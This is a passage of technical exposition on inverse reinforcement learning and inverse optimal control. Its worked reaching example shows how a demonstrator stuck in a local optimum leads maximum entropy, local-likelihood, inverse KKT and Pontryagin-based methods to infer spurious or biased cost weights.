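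Ziebart and colleagues point out that a learner that matches the demonstrator's features performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. Here, trajectories drawn from the fitted model do have the same average true cost as the recorded reaches, 14.5. But the model with the true weight would average 10.6. The guarantee allows this gap because it only covers doing as well as the demonstrator, who was stuck in a local optimum.

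The harm from the fitted weight depends on how it is used. Only the scale of the cost is wrong, so a robot that takes the lowest-cost path under $a = 1.6$ still goes left and does better than the demonstrator. A robot that predicts the person's next reach will wrongly give the left side a probability of 65%. If an engineer adds a term in fixed units, such as a penalty for spilling a drink, path length will count for about a sixth of what it should relative to that term.

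### A harmless cup

The more serious error appears when the observer has another feature to blame. Put a cup beside the left end of the bar, so that every path round the left passes it and no path round the right does. The demonstrator does not mind the cup at all. The observer does not know this and fits

$$c = a\left(\text{length} + \frac{y^2}{2}\right) + w \cdot \text{cup},$$

where the cup feature is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the true $w$ is 0. Say the observer has 20 reaches, all on the right, and starts from a mild prior belief that $w$ is near zero, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The weight $a$ has no prior.

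Let $q = s(0.4a - w)$ be the model's probability of the left side. At the best fit,

$$\frac{1}{2a} = 0.05 + 0.4q, \qquad 20q = \frac{w}{25} .$$

In the second equation, $20q$ is the number of left reaches the model predicts, none of which happened. This term increases $w$, and the prior counteracts it. The solution is $a \approx 8.9$ and $w \approx 7.7$, with $q$ at about 1.5%.

The ratio $w/a$, about 0.87, is the most extra length a robot with this cost would travel to avoid the cup. It would take a path almost twice as long as the short one to stay away from a harmless cup. The cup weight is a spurious preference, one the demonstrator does not have but the observer infers because it makes the detour look sensible.

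The recorded detour was only 0.4, so the inferred preference is more than twice as strong as it needs to be to make the right side better. At $w = 0.4a$ the two sides would have equal costs, and the model would predict ten left reaches out of 20. To make 20 right reaches out of 20 likely, the right side has to be better by about 4.2 units. An observer who assumed strict optimality would need no such margin and could infer a preference just strong enough to justify a detour of 0.4, but every larger cup weight would also make the right side optimal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of strict optimality is not robust to any error about how the demonstrator behaves, while Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, tolerates many kinds of error. It does not tolerate a demonstrator who is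 stuck, for a reason explained in the discussion of temperature below.

With one weight, the observer could at least see that something was wrong, since the predicted scatter was six times too large and the predicted sides were mostly wrong. With the cup added as a feature, the model predicts a variance of 0.11 and the right side 98.5% of the time, and both fit the data well. Adding features, a common response to a poor fit, hides the error here without correcting it.

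The preferences an observer infers depend on which features they have. Suppose there is no cup, but length and deviation get separate weights, with the same mild prior on the weight of length. The weight on deviation is then exactly 10, and the weight on length is about −8, as if the demonstrator liked long paths. In a real reach, the data would contradict this, because a demonstrator who liked long paths would also wander on the right side. But nothing on the right side can contradict an inferred preference about the cup. The observer therefore tends to infer spurious preferences about features that hardly vary near the demonstrated path.

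*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes the closest published analogue, in which a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with the cheaper, fuller packet next to it concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The cheaper packet corresponds to the left side of the bar. Unlike the shopper, a stuck demonstrator can see the alternative, but the likelihood is wrong for the same reason: it counts an option that was not part of the choice.

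Freedman and colleagues also simulated the problem on grids where a robot has to learn how much a person dislikes lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal square, so they demonstrated a long path through some lava even though another path avoided it altogether. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that other path. Its resulting plan was worth 0.67 less than the one it would have made with the right set of options, on a scale where the goal was worth 2.

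The results were milder in their randomized tests, where the median loss was zero for every type of mistake about the options. A wrong set of options often left the robot's best plan unchanged. But each inference used a single demonstration, and the error could grow much larger if a person reached round the bar twenty times.

A learner that knows how a demonstrator is limited can avoid much of the resulting error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a person is irrational with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for the nearer of two rewards because the other lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearer reward cannot be much worse. Across simulated tasks, assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than differences between the types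 of irrationality did. By the same reasoning, a stuck demonstrator causes errors mainly because the learner's model cannot represent getting stuck.

### Why more reaches do not help

An observer who suspects the cup weight might ask for more reaches. If the bar, the cup and the demonstrator stay the same, the answer gets worse:

| Reaches, all on the right | Fitted $a$ | Cup weight $w$ | Detour accepted to avoid the cup |
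|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.90 | 7.7 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 9.84 | 10.1 | 1.03 |
| 2,000 | 9.98 | 12.3 | 1.23 |

The weight $a$ approaches its true value of 10, which makes the result look more trustworthy. The cup weight $w$ grows without limit, by a little over two units for every tenfold increase in data. Without the prior, the fit has no finite solution even for 20 reaches, because a larger $w$ raises the likelihood as long as the model gives the left side any probability.

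When only the length weight is free, the estimate converges, but to the wrong value. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's actual behaviour. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to modelled probability, averaged over what the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator follows the model, the divergence is zero at the true weights, so the estimate converges to them. Here the demonstrator does not follow the model, and the estimate converges to $a = 1.6$. The standard error calculated from the curvature of the likelihood is about 0.47 for 20 reaches and 0.05 for 2,000, so the observer becomes more certain of an estimate that is a sixth of the true value.

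*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. When the behaviour does not come from the assumed decision model, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it need not be the person's own. Levine and Koltun saw the practical effect in simulation, where maximum entropy learning did not converge to the correct behaviour from locally optimal examples, however many they supplied.

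An estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as data accumulate. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) prove consistency for an estimator that recovers a demonstrator's policy in a nonlinear system with random disturbances. Their calculation is convex, so the observer cannot end up in a local minimum. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy, and no property of the observer's calculation can make up for a demonstrator who does not. In a follow-up, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) add noisy measurements and criticize maximum entropy methods for their strong assumption about how behaviour is distributed, which is "not always valid in practice". That criticism is fair, but assuming exact optimality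 instead does not help with a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum.

An observer who counts the choice of side only once, and uses all 20 reaches only for the scatter, still infers a dislike of the cup. Counting the choice once is reasonable, because the demonstrator went right once, for whatever reason, and then repeated it. It also stops the cup weight from growing with every repetition. But with the same prior, a single choice of the long side still gives $w \approx 5.1$ and an accepted detour of about 0.55. Under the model, a person who doesn't mind the cup has only a 1.8% chance of going right even once, so one such reach is already strong evidence for a dislike of the cup.

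### Letting the temperature vary

Many versions of the model include a temperature that sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to $e^{-\beta c(\tau)}$, where a smaller $\beta$ (a higher temperature) means more randomness. It seems natural to fit $\beta$ along with the costs, so that the detour is treated as noise and doesn't change the cost estimates.

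When all the weights are free, adding $\beta$ doesn't let the model describe any new behaviour, because the likelihood depends only on the products $\beta a$ and $\beta w$. The fit with $\beta = 1$, $a = 8.9$ and $w = 7.7$ is the same as one with $\beta = 0.5$ and both weights doubled, and the robot would accept the same detour of 0.87 in either case.

The temperature does matter if the observer knows some of the weights. Suppose they know that $a = 10$ and that the cup is harmless, and fit only $\beta$. They get $\beta \approx 0.16$, which is equivalent to the one-weight fit, with the same excess scatter and the same 35% probability for the long side. No positive $\beta$ can raise that probability above one half, so at any temperature the probability that 20 independent reaches all take the long side is less than one in a million. The demonstrator's choice of side is extremely regular, and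 this cost does not explain why.

Theory confirms that a mistaken temperature is a mild error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far wrong an inferred reward can be when the assumed model of behaviour differs from the real one. They measure the distance between two rewards so that it is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, Boltzmann rationality and the version of maximum entropy for random dynamics tolerate any error in the temperature. This is because, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a demonstrator with a different temperature behaves exactly like one with the assumed temperature whose reward is multiplied by a constant.

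Both works use a general condition that separates tolerable errors from harmful ones. For the two models just named, Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward stays within a given distance of the true reward only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within that distance. A wrong temperature meets this condition. The stuck demonstrator fails it because he is indifferent to the cup but behaves like someone who strongly dislikes it, which is a very different reward. The observer therefore infers the dislike.

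Villin and colleagues similarly assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator in every environment. They show that the learned reward transfers to other environments about as well as the demonstrator performs there, apart from an estimation error that shrinks with more data. The demonstrator's own shortfall remains. As they write, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." Even this limited guarantee may fail for a stuck demonstrator. If the observer slides the bar and the person keeps to the side they used last, the person will sometimes pass the cup and sometimes avoid it in the same scene, and no fixed weight on the cup explains both.

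The observer could instead try to infer both the cost and the rule by which the demonstrator chooses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that this is impossible in general from behaviour alone. The observer must therefore assume the rule or use another kind of data.

### When the cost gap is small

The people in Warburton's tablet experiment stayed on the longer side only while the difference was small. A demonstrator who is almost optimal might reveal almost the right cost, so the misreading may not matter much in practice. Changing the extra length $D$ of the right side tests this. The true weight stays at 10, the scatter at 0.1, and the prior on the cup weight is unchanged.

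| Extra length $D$ | Cost gap | Fitted $a$, no cup | Cup weight $w$, 20 reaches | Detour accepted to avoid the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.87 |

Without the cup, the error vanishes as the gap shrinks to zero, as expected, but it does so slowly, and even a 10% detour reduces the fitted weight by more than half. With the cup, the error remains even when the two sides are equally long. The demonstrator then loses nothing by always going right, but the observer still infers a cup weight of 4.7.

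The cost gap $D$ measures how much the demonstrator loses, but the error in the inferred cost depends on how far the demonstrator's behaviour is from the model's prediction. For a demonstrator who always goes right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model with the true weights is $\log(1 + e^{10D})$, which is 4.02 for the original detour. It falls only to 0.69 when the routes are equally long and the gap is zero, because the model then predicts an even split.

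Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, bound the expected squared error in the reward weights by a constant times this kind of divergence, so a better model of human behaviour guarantees a smaller maximum error. They also report that small divergences did not cause large reward errors in grid tasks and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and with real human data. But the divergence of a stuck demonstrator does not go to zero as the cost gap does, so their bound would not guarantee a small error here even if it applied.

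Hong and colleagues' result does not apply here, because it requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward weights, to curve downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, both for the model and for the real person. A stuck demonstrator goes right whether they mind the cup a little or not at all, so this function is flat in the cup weight. Hong and colleagues consider their condition natural for many human biases, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They prove that without the condition, an arbitrarily small difference between the person and the model can produce a very large error, though they consider the construction in that proof contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

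Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, showing that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, some pairs of very different rewards produce almost identical behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that none of the three main behavioural models, including strict optimality, is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. These results concern the worst case over all possible rewards, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show that large errors are common. However, the problem arises naturally in the cup example. With $a = 10$, a cup weight of 8 predicts the right side 98.2% of the time and a weight of 12 predicts it 99.97% of the time. Twenty reaches are hardly enough to distinguish the two weights, although the second demonstrator would go 50% farther to avoid the cup.

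A small gap therefore causes harm outside the setting where the observer recorded the reaches. At the original bar with two equal sides, a robot that has learned to avoid the cup goes right and loses nothing. If the bar is removed and the cup stays beside the straight path, the same robot will accept a detour of up to 0.47. A detour of that length has a true cost of 4.7 units, more than the original stuck demonstrator lost by going the long way round.

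## Methods that use only the neighbourhood of the demonstration

An observer can keep untried routes round the left side of the bar from distorting the fit by normalizing only over trajectories close to the recorded one. Levine and Koltun did this in 2012, chiefly for speed, and noted that it also removes the need to assume that the demonstrator found the best route. Other researchers use no probabilities and look for weights under which the recorded movement meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Neither approach leads the observer to infer a dislike of the cup from a reach round the right side, but noise affects the two very differently.

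### Deriving the local likelihood

Levine and Koltun work with rewards, so in this derivation $r = -c$ and a good trajectory sits on a peak. They describe a trajectory by its commands, stacked into one vector $u$ with $d$ entries. Given the starting state and the dynamics, the commands determine the rest of the movement. The maximum entropy probability of the recorded commands is

$$p(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u} ,$$

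and to approximate the denominator, $Z$, they expand the total reward to second order around the recorded commands. For a small change $\delta$,

$$r(u + \delta) \approx r(u) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta .$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the reward with respect to each command, and the Hessian $H$ contains its curvatures. On a peak, the reward curves downwards in every direction. With this expansion in the integral, the factor $e^{r(u)}$ appears above and below the line and cancels, so the height of the reward no longer matters:

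$$p(u) \approx \left[\int e^{\,g^\top \delta + \frac12 \delta^\top H \delta}\, d\delta\right]^{-1} .$$

Completing the square splits the exponent into a constant and a Gaussian part,

$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta = -\tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12\, (\delta + H^{-1}g)^\top H\, (\delta + H^{-1}g) ,$$

and the Gaussian part integrates to $(2\pi)^{d/2}\, |-H|^{-1/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

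$$\log p(u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log |-H| - \tfrac{d}{2} \log 2\pi .$$

The final formula in Levine and Koltun's paper has $|H|$ where this one has $|-H|$, although the line before it has the minus sign. This is a misprint. When $d$ is odd, the determinant of $H$ is negative on every peak, and its logarithm does not exist. (When $d$ is even, the two determinants are equal.)

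### What slope and curvature contribute

If the quadratic approximation were exact, the nearest peak would lie at $\delta = -H^{-1}g$, and moving there would raise the reward by $-\frac12 g^\top H^{-1} g$. The slope term in the log likelihood is therefore minus the reward the demonstrator could still have gained by small improvements. It is zero if the demonstrated movement is exactly at the peak. The curvature term is larger for a steeper peak, because when small deviations reduce the reward more, the predicted movements stay closer together and each has a higher probability density.

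The missed-reward term favours smaller weights, and the curvature term favours larger ones. Doubling every weight doubles the missed reward but adds $\frac{d}{2}\log 2$ to the curvature term. The two effects balance when the missed reward averages $d/2$, or half a unit per command. Without the curvature term, the best weights would all be zero, because zero weights make the missed reward zero.

On the right side of the bar, $r = -a(1.4 + y^2/2)$, so that $g = -ay$, $H = -a$ and $d = 1$. The log likelihood of one reach is

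$$-\tfrac12\, a y^2 + \tfrac12 \log a - \tfrac12 \log 2\pi .$$

With a mean squared deviation of 0.1, the slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to $a$ is $\frac{1}{2a} - 0.05$, which is zero at the true weight, $a = 10$. This is the bracketed expression from the globally normalized fit without the term from the left side, which lowered that fit's estimate to 1.6. The standard error is about 3.2 for 20 reaches and 0.32 for 2,000. The error for 20 reaches is much larger than the global fit's 0.47, but the estimate converges to the true weight.

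A robot with this cost goes left and does better than the demonstrator. This works only because length and deviation share one weight, so the scatter on the right also determines the weight on extra length. If length has a separate weight, the local likelihood does not depend on it, because length adds the same 1.4 to the cost of every path on the idealized right side. The likelihood does not depend on the cup weight either, for the same reason. Under the earlier prior, the cup weight stays at zero with a standard deviation of 5, whereas the global fit put it at 7.7. This removes the spurious preference, but the method would give the same estimate for a demonstrator who really hated the cup.

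### Demonstrations in a valley

The Gaussian integral is finite only if the reward curves downwards in every direction at the demonstration. Some weights don't satisfy this condition, and the formula is invalid for them.

Suppose a soft cushion replaces the bar, centred on the straight line to the target. The hand can push through it for a penalty of $b\, e^{-x^2/0.08}$, where $x$ is how far to the side it crosses the cushion. The demonstrator pushes straight through the middle, at $x = 0$. A path of two straight pieces that crosses at $x$ has length $2\sqrt{0.48^2 + x^2}$, so with a weight of 10 on length the cost has zero slope at $x = 0$ and a curvature of

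$$\frac{10 \times 2}{0.48} - 25\,b \approx 41.7 - 25\,b .$$

The straight path is a local minimum of the cost if $b$ is below about 1.67. For larger $b$, a small step to either side lowers the cost, so the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward. The approximated reward then rises without limit as $\delta$ grows, so the integral diverges and the formula contains the logarithm of a negative number. The true $Z$ is still finite, because the true reward levels off away from the cushion.

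The derivation requires $-H$ to be positive definite, which means that the reward curves downwards along every possible change of the commands. Checking for a negative determinant does not reliably detect violations of this condition. If the reward curves upwards in two directions, the two negative signs cancel in the determinant, and the formula returns a meaningless number.

Starting weights that meet this condition are hard to find, so Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is minus the identity matrix. A weight of $\theta_r$ on this feature adds $\theta_r$ to the downward curvature in every direction. They double $\theta_r$ until $-H$ is positive definite at every demonstration. For a cushion with $b = 3$, the cost has a curvature of −33.3, so doubling from 1 stops at 64, the first value above 33.3.

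The artificial feature is no part of the demonstrator's cost, so its weight has to return to zero. If it falls too fast, $H$ comes close to having no inverse and the computation becomes unstable. Levine and Koltun therefore solve a series of problems, each of which adds

$$-\tfrac12\, \mu\, \theta_r^2 + \lambda\, \theta_r$$

to the log likelihood. After each one they change $\lambda$ to $\lambda - \mu\theta_r$, and multiply $\mu$ by ten if $\theta_r$ has not decreased. Engineers call this an augmented Lagrangian method. As $\theta_r$ shrinks, the real weights have to supply the missing curvature, which for the cushion means that $b$ must fall below 1.67 if the weight on length stays at 10. Small steps cannot cross back into the forbidden region, because $\log|-H|$ goes to minus infinity at its edge.

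The method's remaining slow step is computing $H^{-1}g$. A command affects every later state, so $g$ and $H$ both combine its direct effect on the reward with its effects through those states. Solving the resulting equations directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of time steps. Levine and Koltun drop the part of $H$ that involves second derivatives of the dynamics, which amounts to treating the dynamics as linear around the demonstration. Backward and forward passes along the trajectory then give the likelihood and its gradient in time proportional to the trajectory's length. They found similar results without this approximation. The observer never has to compute an optimal path, which most earlier methods do repeatedly.

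### Learning from locally optimal paths across a plane

Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated demonstrator who moved across a plane in continuous steps. The true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits, and subtracted the squared size of every step. The features were 25 Gaussian bumps on an even grid and the squared step size. A path to the centre could pass a pit on either side.

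They made locally optimal examples by starting from random commands and improving them step by step, and globally optimal ones by solving the task on a fine division of the plane. They ran each test eight times, with new random starting points and increasing numbers of examples. To score a learned reward, they took 32 new starting points, found the globally optimal path from each under the learned reward and under the true one, and compared the true reward of the two paths. A learner could therefore score well only if its reward led to good routes, so copying the examples' local shape was not enough.

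The local method has two versions. One learns a weighted sum of features, and the other learns a Gaussian process, a flexible nonlinear function of the features, from its values at points on the demonstrated paths. In the experiments, both converged to the correct behaviour with locally optimal examples, but the weighted sum needed fewer of them. The maximum entropy learner mentioned earlier, which failed to converge, divided states and actions into a grid.

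Local optimality is a more likely cause than the grid of the difference in results between locally and globally optimal examples. The failure to converge does not show this on its own, because the grid also introduces error. But the learner used a grid with both kinds of examples, and an error that came only from the grid would be just as large when the examples were globally optimal. Levine and Koltun report the failure for examples that are only locally optimal, and mention discretization error as an additional problem. The comparison is imperfect because the globally optimal examples also started out as solutions on a grid and may have suited a grid-based learner better.

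The experiment also suits local methods better than the bar example does. Random starting points and random initial commands lead to different local optima, so the examples together probably passed close to every pit, on several sides. Each path then showed the slope of the reward along it, and 25 overlapping bumps could combine these slopes into one map of the reward. The demonstrator at the bar repeats a single path that never passes the cup, so the good result on the plane does not carry over to the bar, however many reaches are recorded.

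In another test, Levine and Koltun learned three driving styles from people's 13-second drives in a simulator. The learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human drivers, and the learned tailgating style averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3. Because nobody knows the drivers' true reward, these figures measure only how closely the learned behaviour matches theirs, and we can't tell from them whether a driver was stuck in a local optimum.

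### Whether local optimality is a weaker assumption

Levine and Koltun interpret their approximation as assuming that the demonstrator improves a movement locally instead of planning globally. They call this assumption "strictly less restrictive" than global optimality. This is right for exact optima, since a method that accepts all local optima also accepts every demonstrator whom a global method would accept.

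Under the globally normalized model with $b = 3$, a noisy demonstrator occasionally pushes straight through the cushion, and this path has a definite probability density. The local likelihood is undefined for the same path and the same $b$, so it rules out the true cost of a demonstrator whom the global model describes correctly. The local model assumes a different kind of noise, in which every recorded movement is a small deviation from a nearby peak.

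Accepting more demonstrators also means learning less from each of them. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not use global optimality when it is present, and that methods which do can infer more from each example. Suppose a demonstrator compares the two sides before every reach and goes left past the cup 20 times out of 20. Under the global model, a cup weight of 6 would give each reach a probability of 12%, and all 20 together less than one in $10^{18}$, so an observer who uses that model can rule out a weight that high. The local likelihood is the same for a cup weight of 6 as for zero, so an observer who uses it ignores the choice of side, which is the best evidence in the data.

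The better likelihood depends on whether the demonstrator compared the sides, and the observer has to decide this before fitting anything. The choice also affects prediction. *Diversity in Action* extends the local method to two road users who react to each other, and describes the resulting policy as an approximation that works best close to the reference trajectory. A policy built around a reach on the right predicts further reaches on the right. This is a good prediction for a stuck demonstrator, though the model does not explain why the demonstrator stays on that side.

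### Paths that press against an obstacle

A real hand taking the shortest path round the right end of the bar presses against it, unlike the hand in the idealized reach. The cost then has a nonzero gradient at the demonstration, even though no feasible change to the path lowers the cost.

The local likelihood has no place for such a constraint. Describe the path by the point $x = 0.51$ at which it passes the end of the bar. Its length $2\sqrt{0.48^2 + x^2}$ has a slope of 1.46 and a curvature of 1.34 there, so the formula registers a missed reward of

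$$\frac{(1.46\,a)^2}{2 \times 1.34\,a} \approx 0.79\,a .$$

The best fit sets this equal to one half, which gives $a \approx 0.63$. The demonstrator took the shortest path round the right side, but the estimate implies that they hardly care about length, because the formula treats moving into the bar as an improvement they failed to make.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions deal with this. Write each constraint as $h_i(\tau) \le 0$. At a local optimum (given mild regularity conditions), there are numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called multipliers, such that

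$$\nabla c(\tau) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla h_i(\tau) = 0 ,$$

with $\lambda_i = 0$ for every constraint that the trajectory does not touch. At the end of the bar, $h = 0.51 - x$ and the condition is $1.46\,a - \lambda = 0$. The multiplier acts like the force with which the bar pushes back.

*Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) turns these conditions into a learning method for tasks in which a robot touches things, such as sliding a box or opening a door. The method inserts the recorded trajectory into the left-hand side and finds the weights that minimise its squared length, the residual. For any given weights, the best multipliers have a simple formula. With these multipliers, the residual measures only the part of the cost's slope that the active constraints cannot cancel. It is quadratic in the weights, so a fast standard solver can minimise it without computing an optimal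 movement.

Without a further constraint, setting all the weights to zero always solves the problem, since any movement satisfies the conditions under a flat cost. Englert and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They point out that an observer could instead require positive curvature at the demonstrations, as Levine and Koltun do. The choice of rule also fixes the overall scale of the weights, which the conditions leave open. At the end of the bar, $a = 1$ fits as well as $a = 10$, with a multiplier ten times smaller. First-order conditions can determine the ratios between weights, but not how closely a person keeps to the optimum.

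Englert and colleagues compared the local likelihood with inverse KKT on a small problem in which a point had to touch a line on its way to a goal. The local likelihood has no constraints, so they gave it the contact as a feature of the cost. After training on four scenarios, the local likelihood reproduced them slightly better than inverse KKT (a total error of 0.015 against 0.027), but did worse on eight new ones (0.65 against 0.47). With so few scenarios, these errors are too close to favour either method. The advantage of treating the contact as a constraint is clearer, since inverse KKT stayed on the line to within rounding error while the local likelihood missed it by about 0.001.

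In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use the same KKT conditions to learn unknown constraints that several tasks share when the cost is also uncertain. They argue that asking people for nearly globally optimal demonstrations can be unreasonable because people are not always experts. At the bar, an observer who insisted on global optimality could explain the detour equally well by an invisible obstacle on the left or by a dislike of the cup, but the KKT conditions require neither explanation.

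### Conditions that hold at every moment

For movements in continuous time, the corresponding conditions come from Pontryagin's principle. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, consider a state $x(t)$ that changes at the rate $f(x, u)$ under the command $u(t)$, and a cost that adds up weighted features $\theta^\top \phi(x, u)$ over time. They combine the two in the Hamiltonian

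$$\mathcal{H} = \theta^\top \phi(x, u) + p^\top f(x, u) .$$

The new quantity $p(t)$, the costate, is the rate at which the remaining cost would change if something shifted the state slightly at time $t$. If the trajectory is a local optimum, then at every moment

$$\dot p = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial u} = 0 .$$

The equation on the left carries the effects of the future back to the present. The one on the right holds when no small change to the current command would lower the cost. Since the observer has recorded $x$ and $u$, the only unknowns are $\theta$ and $p$, and both equations are linear in them. Johnson and colleagues minimize the squared violation of the two equations over the whole movement, using standard tools from control theory. Setting all the weights to zero is again a perfect solution, so they fix one weight in advance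 to exclude it.

One of the test systems closely resembles a demonstrator stuck in a local optimum. A thin elastic rod with both ends held in place comes to rest only in a shape that locally minimizes its elastic energy, and it stays there even if another shape has lower energy. The task was to infer the rod's stiffness from its shape. Over 50 trials, the new method's average error in the weights was about 0.00004. Three earlier methods, which repeatedly solve for the best shape under trial weights, had errors between 0.03 and 0.97 and took 9 to 95 seconds, compared with one second for the new method.

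These observations were perfect, apart from numerical tolerances, and the features were correct. When Johnson and colleagues added an unknown term to the true cost, their method kept its advantage only while the term was small. Their formulation also has no state constraints, so it would have to represent the bar as a cost.

### Maxima and saddle points

A first-order condition holds wherever the slope is zero, which includes the worst trajectories as well as the best. On the right side of the bar, the residual is $ay$ and its average square is $0.1\,a^2$. This average is the same for $a = 1$ and $a = -1$, although a demonstrator with $a = -1$ wants to be as far as possible from $y = 0$.

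Requiring non-negative weights rules out this example but does not solve the problem. For the hand that pushes through the middle of the cushion, the slope is zero for every $b$, so a first-order method accepts $b = 3$ and $b = 1$ equally, even though with $b = 3$ the demonstrator would do better by moving to either side. This path can be a saddle point in the full space of trajectories, since adding wiggles to it still makes it worse.

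A second-order check distinguishes these cases. The observer computes the curvature of the cost plus the multipliers times the constraints, and requires it to be positive in every direction in which the active constraints leave the hand free to move. For the cushion this gives $b < 1.67$, a bound that the slope alone does not provide. The local likelihood includes such a check whenever its observer keeps $-H$ positive definite. Inverse KKT and the method of Johnson and colleagues do not, so an observer using either method has to check the fitted weights separately.

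Some bad trajectories pass even a test for positive curvature. In Loewen's example, where the cost is the integral of velocity cubed, steady motion at $v = 1$ is a minimum among paths with similar velocities. The costate there is −3, so the Hamiltonian as a function of velocity is $v^3 - 3v$. It has zero slope and positive curvature at $v = 1$, but its value is −2 there and −702 at $v = -9$. A method that only sets the slope to zero therefore accepts steady motion, even though it violates Pontryagin's full principle, which requires the command at each moment to have the lowest Hamiltonian of all possible commands.

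The longer path around the bar passes all of these tests. Briefly changing the command hardly moves the hand, so it cannot bring the hand to the other side of the bar. Any test that depends only on costs near the demonstrated path will miss the shorter path.

### How much noise these methods tolerate

Inverse KKT imposes the KKT conditions on the recorded movement, which never satisfies them exactly. Englert and colleagues added Gaussian noise to optimal movements of a simulated seven-joint arm, learned the weights, and checked whether the arm still came within 1 cm of its target. The arm failed to do so once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.00002. They concluded that the method requires optimal demonstrations.

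More data do not remove the error, because it is systematic. In *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, Menner and Zeilinger (2020) proved that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, noise biases the weights that minimize the residual. Among weights with the correct ratios, the residual is smallest when all the weights are zero. Fixing the scale of the weights rules out this solution but leaves the ratios biased.

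A variation on the reach shows how large the bias can be. Let the demonstrator on the right side have two aims for $y$, with the cost

$$w_1 \times 10\,\frac{y^2}{2} + w_2\,\frac{(y - 1)^2}{2} ,$$

and equal weights. The best compromise is $y = 1/11 \approx 0.09$. The reaches scatter around it with a variance of 0.1, and the observer has any number of them.

| Way of fitting | Share of weight on the steep aim | Share on the flat aim | Best $y$ under the fitted cost |
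|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Local likelihood | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Smallest residual, weights add up to one | 7% | 93% | 0.59 |
| Optimal movement closest to the data | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |

Scatter produces large slopes in a steep cost and small ones in a flat cost, so the observer can reduce the residual by shifting weight to the aim with the flat cost, regardless of what the person wants. The local likelihood avoids this by dividing the squared slope by the curvature. Englert and colleagues identify this weighting by the inverse Hessian as one of the differences between the two objectives. They accept its absence because their method can handle constraints and be solved quickly.

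In the method in the last row of the table, the observer treats the recording as a noisy copy of an optimal movement and looks for the weights whose optimal movement comes closest to it. Menner and Zeilinger proved that a version that also allows for uncertainty about the starting state gives the true weights in expectation. In 1,000 simulated trials at each combination of noise levels, its errors grew more slowly than those of the residual method as noise increased. It took about three seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the residual method.

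By 2024 the case against the plain residual was strong. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) write that noise is inherent in human movement and that researchers should not use inverse KKT in its current form. They add that studies recommending it seldom recompute a movement from the inferred weights to check whether it matches the person's. In *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Optimal Control Methods*, Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) analyse when methods that minimize the residual of Pontryagin's conditions are applicable.

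### Fitting a stationary path near the recorded one

Finding the optimal movement closest to the data is normally a bilevel problem, in which an outer search adjusts the weights and an inner search computes the optimal movement for each set of weights. Bečanović and colleagues replace the inner search with its KKT conditions and solve for the weights and the movement together as a single-level problem. The conditions apply to a smooth fitted movement, and the noisy recording affects the solution only through its distance from that movement.

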